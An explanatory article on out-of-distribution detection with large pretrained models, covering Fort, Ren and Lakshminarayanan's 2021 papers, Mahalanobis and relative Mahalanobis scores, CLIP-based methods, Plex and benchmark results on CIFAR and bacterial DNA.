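# Balaji Lakshminarayanan on out-of-distribution detection with large pretrained models

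## The problem of recognising unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that belong to none of a machine-learning classifier's classes. A network that sorts pictures into a hundred kinds of object will assign one of those labels to any picture, even one of a different kind of object, and often with high probability. A detector gives each input a confidence score, so that low-scoring inputs can go to a person instead of receiving a label. The task is hardest when unfamiliar inputs closely resemble familiar ones.

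Balaji Lakshminarayanan, a machine-learning researcher who works on predictive uncertainty, was the last author of two June 2021 papers on detecting unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reported large gains from extensively pretrained transformers. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, modified a standard confidence score. Lakshminarayanan took his PhD at the Gatsby Unit of University College London, under Yee Whye Teh, and worked at DeepMind before joining Google Brain. His Google Research profile, *Balaji Lakshminarayanan*, still lists him at Google Brain, which Google merged into Google DeepMind in 2023, so it does not establish his current post.

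### The argument for measuring uncertainty

At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2020, Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan presented *Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*. To the statistical maxim that all models are wrong, they added that "some models that know when they are wrong, are useful". One of their examples was a classifier that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The system accepts a prediction if the classifier's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise refers the case to a human.

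Their slides also assign penalties to the errors. Calling a diseased patient healthy carries a penalty of 10, calling a healthy patient diseased carries a penalty of 1, and a correct answer carries none. If the probability of disease is p, answering "healthy" has an expected penalty of 10p and answering "diseased" has an expected penalty of 1 − p. "Diseased" therefore has the lower expected penalty whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A network that outputs 2% when the right figure is 20% leads to the wrong decision, even though "healthy" is the more likely answer at both figures.

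Lakshminarayanan has made much the same case elsewhere. Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022) wrote in *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems* that a model's inputs in use rarely match its training data. In the abstract for a May 2022 talk, *Building neural networks that know what they don’t know*, Lakshminarayanan (2022) warned of confident errors on inputs far from the training data. An undated abstract for a talk with the same title, in Oregon State University's *AI Seminar*, also lists better representations as a way to improve detection of unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data.

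The 2020 tutorial addressed this worry with a design rule that a model's uncertainty should rise with an input's distance from the training data. The rule works well enough for inputs that are plainly strange. But an unfamiliar input that looks familiar is not far from the training data by any obvious measure, so the rule helps only if the network represents such inputs in a space where they are far away.

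### Near and far outliers

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the classes and data source that the classifier's training covered. The two 2021 papers use out-of-distribution (OOD) only for inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes. The tutorial used the term more broadly, for any difference between training and test data, including corrupted photographs of known objects and changes in how common each class is. A classifier should still label a blurred photograph of a known object correctly, but it has no correct label available for an object from an unknown class.

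Such an object is harder to catch when its class is closer to the known ones. Fort and colleagues take the distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD tasks from *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) and illustrate it with three public image collections. The classifier trains on CIFAR-100, which contains tiny colour photographs in 100 classes, including mammals, fish, flowers, trees, household devices and vehicles. The outliers come from SVHN, which contains house-number digits photographed from the street, for the far-OOD test, and from CIFAR-10 for the near-OOD test. CIFAR-10's ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

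An image of a house number differs from everything in CIFAR-100 in both subject and style, so a detector can reject it using crude cues of colour and texture. CIFAR-10 offers few such cues, because both CIFAR sets consist of 32-by-32-pixel photographs from the same larger pool of web images. A CIFAR-10 cat therefore looks like a CIFAR-100 photograph, and it also resembles a leopard or a tiger, which are both CIFAR-100 classes. To reject the cat, a detector has to pick up what separates cats from the animals in CIFAR-100, even though the training set contains no cats.

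Papers write this test as "CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10", with the training set first. Swapping the two gives a different test with different results.

### Measuring a detector

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every ID input is paired with every OOD input, AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the ID input has the higher score. Suppose a detector gives three ID inputs confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs confidences of 0.6 and 0.2. That makes six pairs. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both OOD inputs, so four pairs are in the right order. The ID input at 0.4 scores higher than the OOD input at 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.6, which adds one more. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 83%.

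Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. An AUROC well below 50%, which does occur, means that outliers tend to score as more familiar than in-distribution inputs. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold and is unaffected by the proportion of outliers in the test set. However, an operator cannot tell from it how many mistakes to expect once a threshold is set.

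FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so lower is better. Papers differ on which group counts as positive. Some set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, and report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Others set it so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and report the share of ID inputs it flags by mistake.

The five scores above show the difference if 100% replaces 95%. To pass all three ID inputs, the threshold has to be just under 0.4, which lets through one of the two outliers (the one at 0.6), an error rate of 50%. To catch both outliers, the threshold has to be just above 0.6, which wrongly flags one of the three ID inputs (the one at 0.4), an error rate of 33%. Because the same detector and scores can give either rate, two FPR95 figures are comparable only if both papers hold the same group at 95%.

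### Two confidence scores

The two main scores in the 2021 papers are both computed from an ordinary classifier. Its layers turn an image into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a final layer turns the embedding into one raw score per class. Researchers can train the classifier from scratch on the task's data, or they can pre-train it on a large general collection, such as ImageNet-21k with its roughly 21,000 labelled classes, and then continue training on the task's data, which is called fine-tuning. With pre-training, the embedding reflects far more kinds of object than the classifier has to name.

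The simpler score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. The softmax function converts the raw scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for the $K$ classes into probabilities that add up to one, and MSP is the largest of them:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) measures how far the leading class is ahead of its rivals, because only the differences between the raw scores count. With three classes and raw scores of 5, 2 and 1, the top probability is about 94%, and it is the same with scores of 1, −2 and −3. An input that fits every class badly can therefore still get a high MSP if it fits one of them a little less badly. Fort and colleagues nevertheless call MSP an ideal baseline, because it needs no extra computation and, in their judgement, is only slightly worse than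 other techniques.

Mahalanobis distance (MD) works on the embedding. Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced it for this purpose in 2018. The method treats each class as a cloud of points with a centre and a shape, and it measures how far a new input lies from the nearest cloud. Write $z$ for the embedding of the new input $x$, and $z_i$ for the embedding of training example $i$, whose class is $y_i$. There are $N$ training examples in all, $N_k$ of them in class $k$. Then:

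$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} z_i \qquad\qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \mu_{y_i})(z_i - \mu_{y_i})^\top$$

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = (z - \mu_k)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (z - \mu_k) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{confidence}(x) = -\min_k \mathrm{MD}_k(z)$$

The class mean $\mu_k$ is the average embedding of class $k$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the training embeddings vary around their own class means in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse rescales the gap between $z$ and $\mu_k$, so that a gap counts for more in directions where the training embeddings vary less.

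Take a case with two directions, where the variance is 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second. An input 2 units from the mean along the first direction has a distance of 4/4 = 1. An input 2 units away along the second has a distance of 4/0.25 = 16, and is much more suspect. The last step keeps the distance to the nearest class and puts a minus sign in front, so that a high score means a familiar input. (The formula gives a squared distance, strictly speaking, and Fort and colleagues also halve it. Neither detail changes the order of the scores, so neither changes the AUROC.)

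Every class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix, which Ren and colleagues say is meant to avoid under-fitting errors. Sharing also helps when each class has few images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, while the embedding of a standard mid-sized Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer architecture to patches of an image, has 768 dimensions. Five hundred points are too few to determine how a class spreads in 768 dimensions, and a covariance matrix estimated from them has no inverse. Pooling all 50,000 images avoids this problem but assumes that every class scatters in the same way.

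MD is popular largely because it needs no retraining and no examples of outliers. But it does need an embedding that places unknown classes away from the known ones, and training doesn't directly encourage this. The network is trained to tell the known classes apart, so an unknown class may land anywhere. Fort and colleagues plotted an example using the embedding of ResNet-20, a small convolutional network that they trained only on CIFAR-100. The clusters for different classes overlapped, and CIFAR-10 automobiles received low Mahalanobis distances, as if they were familiar. The first of the 2021 papers replaces the network that produces the embedding, and the second changes the formula to a relative Mahalanobis distance.

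### Bacteria as a test case

CIFAR is an artificial test, since no practical application requires a classifier to recognise leopards but reject cats. Lakshminarayanan had already helped to build a more practical test. Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models*, described the identification of bacteria from fragments of their DNA, which matters for diagnosing sepsis and tracing contaminated food. Biologists keep discovering new classes of bacteria. Once in use, a classifier that scored very well on the classes known when it was trained can confidently misidentify a new organism as belonging to one of them.

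To imitate this, the team cut published genomes into sequences of 250 letters, a length that sequencing machines commonly produce, and divided the classes by date of discovery. They trained the classifier on 10 classes known before 2011 and took the test outliers from 60 classes discovered after 2016. This is a near-OOD task because all the classes are bacteria and all the sequences use the same four letters.

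The team first tried a generative model, which learns how probable any given sequence is. The probabilities for old and new bacteria largely overlapped, although the unfamiliar sequences should have been less probable. The same approach did worse on images. A model trained on pictures of clothing usually assigned higher probabilities to handwritten digits than to clothing. Its AUROC was 0.089, meaning that it put about 91% of pairs in the wrong order. Ren and Lakshminarayanan traced the failure to the background. Digit images contain more empty black pixels, which are very easy to predict, and these outweigh the meaningful part of the image when the model calculates its probability.

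Their solution was to train a second model on randomly mutated inputs, which keep little except the background, and to score each input by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. This raised the AUROC to 0.994 on the clothing and digits. The method beat 12 others on the bacteria, but its inventors wrote that it was still not accurate enough for real use. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which came later, is based on the same idea of cancelling out what all inputs have in common.

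### Results before June 2021

Fort and colleagues report the best earlier results on each task. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and house numbers as the outliers, several methods came close to 99% AUROC, which means ranking about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the best figure was around 85%, or roughly fifteen wrong pairs in a hundred, from a hybrid model by Hongjie Zhang and colleagues that joins a classifier to a generative model. For the bacteria, the best result was 66%, which is about one wrong pair in three and not very far above guessing. A method could therefore be nearly perfect on the far-OOD task and still be of little use on the near-OOD ones.

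There were already signs that pre-training would help. Hendrycks, Lee and Mantas Mazeika showed in 2019 that it improves OOD detection in older, non-transformer image networks. In 2020 Hendrycks and other colleagues found that pre-trained transformers improve OOD detection in text. Neither result covered vision transformers, which were only months old at the start of 2021, or settled whether pre-training would also help detect image and genomic outliers that closely resemble the training classes.

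## Benchmark results with pretrained transformers

Fort and colleagues kept the existing confidence scores and changed the network that produces the embeddings. They took a publicly released Vision Transformer (ViT), pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and fine-tuned all of its parameters to classify CIFAR-100, without using any CIFAR-10 images. They then scored the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 test images with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and with the Mahalanobis distance (MD), which they fitted to the CIFAR-100 training embeddings.

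Fine-tuning, as well as pre-training, helps separate outliers from the training classes. When the team plotted the embeddings of a ViT that had only been pre-trained, the CIFAR-100 classes were distinct, but MD did not clearly separate the outliers from them. After fine-tuning, each class formed a tight cluster, and the CIFAR-10 automobiles, which the small ResNet-20 had not separated from the training classes, lay far from every cluster. The team's intuition, which they do not test, is that large-scale pre-training makes a classifier less prone to "shortcut learning", meaning reliance on superficial cues that happen to separate the training classes.

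### Results on CIFAR

The mid-sized ViT-B reached an AUROC of 95.53% with MD, compared with an earlier best of about 85%. A hybrid that places a ResNet-50 in front of the transformer reached 96.23%, which means it ranked about four pairs in a hundred wrongly. A larger model, ViT-L, and an ensemble of ViTs both scored higher still. The table gives Fort and colleagues' results for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

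| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC with MD | AUROC with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 (ResNet) | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT R101x3 (ResNet) | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |
| DINO ViT-B (pre-trained without labels) | 88.95% | 88.78% | 81.25% |
| ViT-B, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.71% | 93.05% | 88.82% |
| ViT-B | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
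| Hybrid R50+ViT-B | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% |
| ViT-L | 94.73% | 97.98% | 94.28% |
| ViT ensemble | not given | 98.11% | 95.15% |

A detector with an AUROC of 96% can still raise many false alarms. The team set their FPR95 threshold to catch 95% of the outliers, and at that threshold the hybrid wrongly flagged 18.73% of the CIFAR-100 images. Each test set has 10,000 images, so the hybrid raised about 1,870 false alarms while catching 9,500 outliers. This ratio looks better because half of the test inputs are outliers. If only one input in a hundred were an outlier, the same threshold would produce nearly twenty false alarms for every outlier caught.

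The hybrid outperformed earlier methods only on the near-OOD test. On the far-OOD test with house numbers, it scored 97.80%, slightly below the roughly 99% that earlier methods had reached.

Some of the remaining errors come from the test itself. The CIFAR-10 images that the network ranked as most in-distribution included a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. Fox and kangaroo are CIFAR-100 classes, so accepting these images was correct. The next images in the ranking were automobiles and trucks that resemble CIFAR-100's buses, streetcars and pickup trucks. At 32 by 32 pixels, a person might not be able to tell them apart either.

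Fort and colleagues also report a human AUROC of about 96%, from taking the test themselves on 3,780 images. This figure is only loosely comparable with the network's. Their task was to pick out the CIFAR-10 images, which meant remembering ten classes, while the network had to know a hundred. They acknowledge that this is easier. They also gave yes-or-no answers, for which the AUROC is the average of the success rates on the two groups of images, whereas the network's AUROC comes from graded scores. The team does not present 96% as the best a person could do.

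### What caused the gain

Fort and colleagues credit "large-scale pre-trained transformers" in the published abstract, but only "large-scale pre-training" in the version on Google's research site. The experiments do not fully support either wording.

Pre-training on a large dataset was not enough by itself. The team tested Big Transfer (BiT), a family of ResNets, using versions pre-trained on the same ImageNet-21k images. The smaller model scored 81.71% with MD, below the earlier best. The larger model classified CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately than ViT-B, but its AUROC was more than five points lower. So the architecture affected out-of-distribution detection in a way that classification accuracy does not explain.

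MLP-Mixer, which is not a transformer because it uses simple fully connected layers instead of self-attention, scored 95.31%, almost level with ViT-B. The team concludes that pre-training helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. The scores are consistent with this, but the reason is unclear. It may be that ViT and MLP-Mixer cut the image into patches and BiT does not, but the networks also differ in size and training recipe. The comparison also lacks a ViT trained on CIFAR-100 alone, which would show how much pre-training adds when the architecture stays the same.

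Labels seem to matter too. A ViT pre-trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, reached 88.78%. An ordinary ViT-B scored 93.05% when the team stopped its fine-tuning early to roughly match the DINO model's accuracy. They attribute the gap of about four points to the labels. They describe the DINO model as pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images, but *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) lists DINO among models pre-trained on the standard ImageNet, which has 1.28 million. If the team's model was also pre-trained on the smaller dataset, the gap reflects the amount of data as well as the labels. The labels may also have taught the ordinary ViT some of the supposedly unfamiliar classes, an objection that later critics developed.

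### Larger photographs and bacterial DNA

The gain was smaller on a test with full-sized photographs. The team fine-tuned a ViT on ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and used Places365, a collection of scene photographs, as the outliers. MaxLogit, which uses the classifier's highest class score before the conversion to probabilities, did best at 89.43%. MD, the best method on CIFAR, scored 87.35%, and MSP scored 82.79%. Earlier results with a ResNet-101 were 83% for MaxLogit and 79% for MSP.

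Fort and colleagues adapted BERT, a transformer developed for text, to bacterial DNA. They hid 15% of the letters in each sequence and trained the network to fill them in. It filled in 48% correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four letters. They then fine-tuned it to recognise the 10 known classes. AUROC with MD rose from 64.75% to 77.49%, and with MSP from 65.84% to 73.53%.

This experiment cannot separate the effect of pre-training from that of the architecture, because the baseline was a convolutional network without pre-training. The pre-training included unlabelled validation sequences, some from bacteria outside the 10 known classes, though not from the 60 test classes. The team also used validation outliers and validation sequences from the known classes to choose which saved version of the network to test for each score.

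The team measured the genetic distance from each of the 60 new classes to its nearest known class. One would expect more distant classes to be easier to detect. The convolutional network with MD showed no such correlation, but the pre-trained transformer did, which suggests that the new embedding reflects biology. The detector was still far from practical use, since catching 95% of the new bacteria meant flagging 68% of the sequences from known ones.

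### Learning from a few known outliers

The team then relaxed the rules and let the detector see some outliers. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a classifier on a large set of known outliers. Fort and colleagues asked how far a handful would go, and called this few-shot outlier exposure. It works as follows:

1. Take the pre-trained and fine-tuned network and use it to turn each image into an embedding.
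2. Collect the training images of the $K$ in-distribution classes, plus a few images from each of $O$ outlier classes.
3. Repeat the outlier images until each outlier class carries about as much weight as an in-distribution class. With one image for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, every image counts 500 times, to match the 500 training images in each CIFAR-100 class.
4. Train a small classifier on the embeddings to tell all $K + O$ classes apart.
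5. For a new image $x$, add up the probabilities of the in-distribution classes:

$$\mathrm{confidence}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} p(c \mid x)$$

The sum differs from MSP when the classifier splits most of its probability between two known classes. For example, an image that gets a probability of 50% for leopard and 45% for tiger almost certainly shows a known animal. MSP gives it a confidence of only 50%, while the sum gives it at least 95%.

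With the hybrid network, one image per outlier class raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 96.23% to 98.70%. Ten images per class gave 99.46%, and a hundred gave 99.67%. These results depended on first fine-tuning the network on CIFAR-100. Without fine-tuning, one image per class gave 88.73% and a hundred gave 97.70%, which is still below the one-image result with fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the CIFAR-100 classes occupy compact regions, so a few examples are enough to mark where the outliers lie.

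On the bacterial genomics benchmark, using one known sequence from each of the 60 outlier classes gave an AUROC of 82.21%. Using 100 per class, or 6,000 known outliers in total, raised it to 88.49%. Merging all the outliers into a single class worked slightly better when examples were few, giving 84.36% with one sequence per class.

### Using only the names of outliers

The weakest form of exposure in the paper needs no outlier images. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text that map both into the same space, so that an image lies close to a text that describes it. It can classify an image by comparing it with a list of candidate labels, without any training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification.

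Fort and colleagues added the names of the outlier classes to the list of in-distribution class names. They converted the similarities into probabilities and again summed those for the in-distribution names. With only CIFAR-100's names, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 69.49%, and adding CIFAR-10's ten names raised it to 94.68%. When the outliers were house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%.

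The extra names have to describe the outliers. The team also tried putting "the opposite of" before each CIFAR-100 name, which requires no knowledge of the outliers, but these phrases did not work in CLIP as a description of everything else, and the AUROC fell to 61.37%.

### The objection that the outliers are not unknown

Both kinds of exposure use examples or names from the same classes that the test then uses as outliers. Training on CIFAR-10 images in effect turns the detector into a 110-class classifier, with ten classes that mean "reject". Such a classifier is useful, but it no longer has to detect anything new. Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) object to the CLIP variant on these grounds in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, writing that assuming a given set of unseen labels is "not practical in real world scenarios".

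Fort and colleagues had partly anticipated the point. They argue that in applications where safety matters, a team may be willing to collect a few known outliers. If operators keep retraining a system, it can also learn from each outlier it catches and recognise similar ones later. And operators may know the names of likely outliers before they have pictures of them.

The reply is reasonable for outliers that recur, but it does not cover classes that nobody has thought of. None of the paper's experiments exposes the detector to some outlier classes and tests it on others. The 99.46% therefore measures how well the detector identifies outliers from classes it was exposed to, and is not directly comparable with the 96.23% that the same network reached without outlier exposure.

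### CLIP without the outlier names

Later researchers looked for ways to keep CLIP's advantages without being given the names of the outliers. Esmaeilpour and colleagues trained a text generator on top of CLIP's image encoder, using a collection of captioned photographs. For each test image, the generator produces a set of words that take the place of the outlier names. In their example, the known classes are airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer and dogs, and the test image shows a boat. The generator does not produce the word "boat", but its other words fit the picture better than the six known names do, so the method correctly rejects the image. They report that it beat the methods they compared it with on five benchmarks by a large margin.

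*CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) returned to negation, which had failed with the phrase "the opposite of". Its method teaches CLIP to respond to prompts with a negative meaning, so the model can identify an outlier directly. A simpler method, published by Ming and colleagues in 2022, compares the image only with the in-distribution names and takes the highest softmax probability.

Adaloglou and colleagues improved on Ming and colleagues' method with pseudo-label probing. CLIP assigns each unlabelled training image to the class name it matches best, and a single linear layer then learns from these labels. With the largest CLIP model, this raised the AUROC by an average of 3.4 points across five tests based on ImageNet. They also found that altering outlier images in ways invisible to a person cut the same model's AUROC from 86.2% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing.

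In work with CLIP, researchers define an outlier as an image that fits none of the class names the user supplies, even if CLIP saw similar images in pre-training. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that CLIP's pre-training data is so broad that "different from the training data" is no longer a workable definition. They add that the usual ImageNet tests use semantically distant outliers, which may be easy to detect, so recent work splits ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown groups.

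### Plex

*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with Lakshminarayanan as last author, treated the detection of unfamiliar inputs as one part of reliability. It tested large pretrained models on 40 datasets for reliability, which it defined to include expressing uncertainty, coping with changed data and learning from few examples. According to the paper's list of contributions, Lakshminarayanan helped set the direction and advised on experiments, including those on unfamiliar classes.

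Plex extends a pre-trained ViT with an efficient ensemble, whose members share most of their weights, and a final layer that models how noisy the labels are for each input. The team wanted a model whose ordinary output works for every task without a specially designed score, so they used MSP as the default. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a plain ViT-L reached 92.9% with MSP and Plex reached 95.4%.

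Changing the score had a larger effect. With MD, Plex reached 98.4% and the plain ViT-L reached 98.2%, well above Plex with MSP. Tran and colleagues therefore recommend Mahalanobis-based scores for the best results, and MaxLogit for a single model when computation is limited. MD requires more computation as the number of classes grows, and they did not compute it for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

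They also found that, across their models, AUROC on unfamiliar classes correlated at 0.99 with predictive performance, and they suggest that prediction may matter more than uncertainty for this task. Fort and colleagues had also seen AUROC rise with accuracy as they fine-tuned their ViTs. Adaloglou and colleagues found that, for CLIP models without fine-tuning, accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the variation in AUROC on each of four tests. However, the pattern holds within families of similar models, and the BiT results show that it can fail between them.

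Plex also provides evidence on the choice of pre-training data. Tran and colleagues applied MD to the embeddings of Plex models that they had not fine-tuned. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the model pre-trained on ImageNet-21k scored 90.2%, while the same architecture pre-trained on JFT, a much larger collection of web images, scored 69.0%. ImageNet-21k also did better in related experiments with few training examples, and they suggest this is because it is closer to the test datasets. Part of JFT's deficit came from using MD, because the relative Mahalanobis distance raised the JFT model to 82.1% and the ImageNet-21k model only to 91.5%.

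## The relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance (MD) ranks about 96% of pairs correctly on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 with a fine-tuned transformer, but about 75% with a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-100, which is worse than even the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Ren and colleagues traced the failure to the way MD adds up its terms and corrected it with a single subtraction, which gives the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD).

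### Where the plain distance goes wrong

MD is a sum over directions. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation, and each has its own variance $\lambda_d$ (an eigenvalue of the matrix). If $l_d$ is the gap between an embedding and the class mean along direction $d$, then

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

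On average, a training image adds about 1 to this sum in each direction, because each gap is divided by the typical gap in that direction. A direction unrelated to an image's class therefore counts as much as one that separates cats from leopards.

Ren and colleagues plotted the terms one by one for a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network that they trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the CIFAR-10 images lay clearly farther out, on average, than the CIFAR-100 test images. In the remaining directions, the two groups had similar distances. The terms for those directions didn't help identify outliers, but there were enough of them that their random variation obscured the difference in the first 120.

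As a remedy, Ryo Kamoi and Kei Kobayashi proposed in 2020 to drop the uninformative directions. Ren and colleagues tried every possible cut-off. The AUROC peaked at 79.72% with the top 76 directions and fell as they added more. But finding that peak requires a set of outliers to test against. RMD needs no cut-off and reached 81.08% in the same comparison.

### Subtracting a background distance

RMD keeps all the directions and subtracts a second distance:

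$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z) = \mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MD}_0(z) = (z - \mu_0)^\top \, \Sigma_0^{-1} \, (z - \mu_0)$$

$$\mathrm{confidence}(x) = -\min_k \mathrm{RMD}_k(z)$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the mean of all the training embeddings and $\Sigma_0$ is their covariance around that mean, both computed without using the labels. Subtracting $\mathrm{MD}_0$ does not change which class is nearest, because $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the same for every class, so it only changes how inputs rank against each other.

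In a direction where all the class means coincide, the embeddings vary as much around their class means as around the overall mean. The two distances then contain the same term, which cancels in the subtraction. Where the class means are spread out, the overall variance is much larger than the variance within a class, so the background term is small and subtracting it leaves most of the class term.

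The score also has a probabilistic reading. The log-density of a Gaussian is a constant minus half the Mahalanobis distance, so if $p_k$ is the Gaussian for class $k$ and $p_0$ the Gaussian for all the training data,

$$\log \frac{p_k(z)}{p_0(z)} = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|} - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{RMD}_k(z)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every input and, because the classes share one covariance matrix, for every class. Ranking inputs by RMD is therefore the same as ranking them by a likelihood ratio that compares how well an input fits its best-matching class with how well it fits the training data as a whole.

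The ratio comes from Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the work behind the bacteria benchmark, with Lakshminarayanan again as last author. They suppose that an input has a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, independent of each other, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. If a second model captures the background equally well, the background cancels in the ratio:

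$$\log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} \approx \log p(x_S) - \log p_0(x_S)$$

For DNA, an important part of the background was GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. The generative model could assign a new organism a high likelihood just because of its GC-content. Taking the ratio made the score roughly independent of GC-content and raised the AUROC on the bacteria from 62.6% to 75.5%.

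The 2019 method needed a separate background model with a mutation rate to tune. The 2021 method instead fits a background Gaussian to the same embeddings, ignoring the labels. Ren and colleagues call this "a good proxy for the background distribution", but a Gaussian fitted to all the classes may also capture features they don't share, and critics argued in 2025 that RMD cannot identify the relevant features.

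### A worked example

Ren and colleagues illustrate the failure with a simple simulation in which each input is a list of 1,024 numbers. The first number averages −1 in one class and +1 in the other, and the remaining 1,023 average 0 in both. The outliers differ only in their first number, which averages −3 or +3. Every number has a standard deviation of 0.25.

The first number alone would separate the groups almost perfectly, since an outlier typically lies 2 units, or 8 standard deviations, from the nearest class mean. But MD sums over all 1,024 numbers. For an ID input, each adds 1 on average, so the squared distance averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. An outlier's shift adds $8^2 = 64$, which raises the average to 1,088 and the standard deviation to 48.

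AUROC is the probability that an outlier's distance is greater than an ID input's. The difference between the two distances averages 64, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{45^2 + 48^2}$, or about 66. A normally distributed quantity with this mean and standard deviation is above zero about 83% of the time. The simulation gave an AUROC of 83.13%.

For RMD, the background Gaussian matches the class Gaussians in the last 1,023 numbers, so those terms cancel. In the first number, its variance is $1^2 + 0.25^2 = 1.0625$ because it covers both classes. An outlier's class term there averages 65 (the 64 plus 1 for noise) and its background term about 8.5, so its RMD averages about 56, compared with 0 for an ID input. The standard deviations are now only about 15 and 1.4, so the two groups hardly overlap, and the AUROC was 100%.

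(Ren and colleagues write that an outlier's log-ratio is nearly zero because neither Gaussian fits it. This is a slip. The broad background Gaussian fits an outlier far less badly than the narrow class Gaussian does, and their own plot shows the RMD of ID inputs near zero and that of outliers well above it.)

The example favors RMD because only one of the 1,024 numbers is informative and the others behave identically for both groups. The subtraction also shrank the outlier's useful signal from 64 to 56, which matters little here because it removed so much noise. In an embedding with little shared noise, the loss could outweigh the benefit.

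### Results before and after fine-tuning

The team compared the scores on networks trained from scratch and on pretrained networks with and without fine-tuning. They added a text benchmark, CLINC, whose classes are the intents behind users' requests and whose outliers are requests that match none of those intents. All figures are AUROC, and MSP is missing where the network had no classifier for the task.

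| Training | Network | Test | MD | RMD | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| From scratch | Convolutional | Bacteria | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
| Pretrained only | ViT-B | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% | – |
| Pretrained only | CLIP | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 71.40% | 81.83% | – |
| Pretrained only | BERT | Bacteria | 48.46% | 60.36% | – |
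| Pretrained only | BERT | CLINC | 75.48% | 91.98% | – |
| Fine-tuned | ViT-B | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| Fine-tuned | BERT | Bacteria | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |
| Fine-tuned | BERT | CLINC | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |

Without fine-tuning, RMD beat MD on every test, often by more than ten points. Its lead over MSP was much smaller, at about one point on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and two and a half on the bacteria. For networks trained from scratch, then, much of the improvement only brought MD up to the level of MSP, the simplest baseline. The subtraction also helped when the team replaced the Gaussians with normalizing flows, a more flexible kind of density model. It raised the AUROC from 76.10% to 78.34%, still below RMD's score with plain Gaussians.

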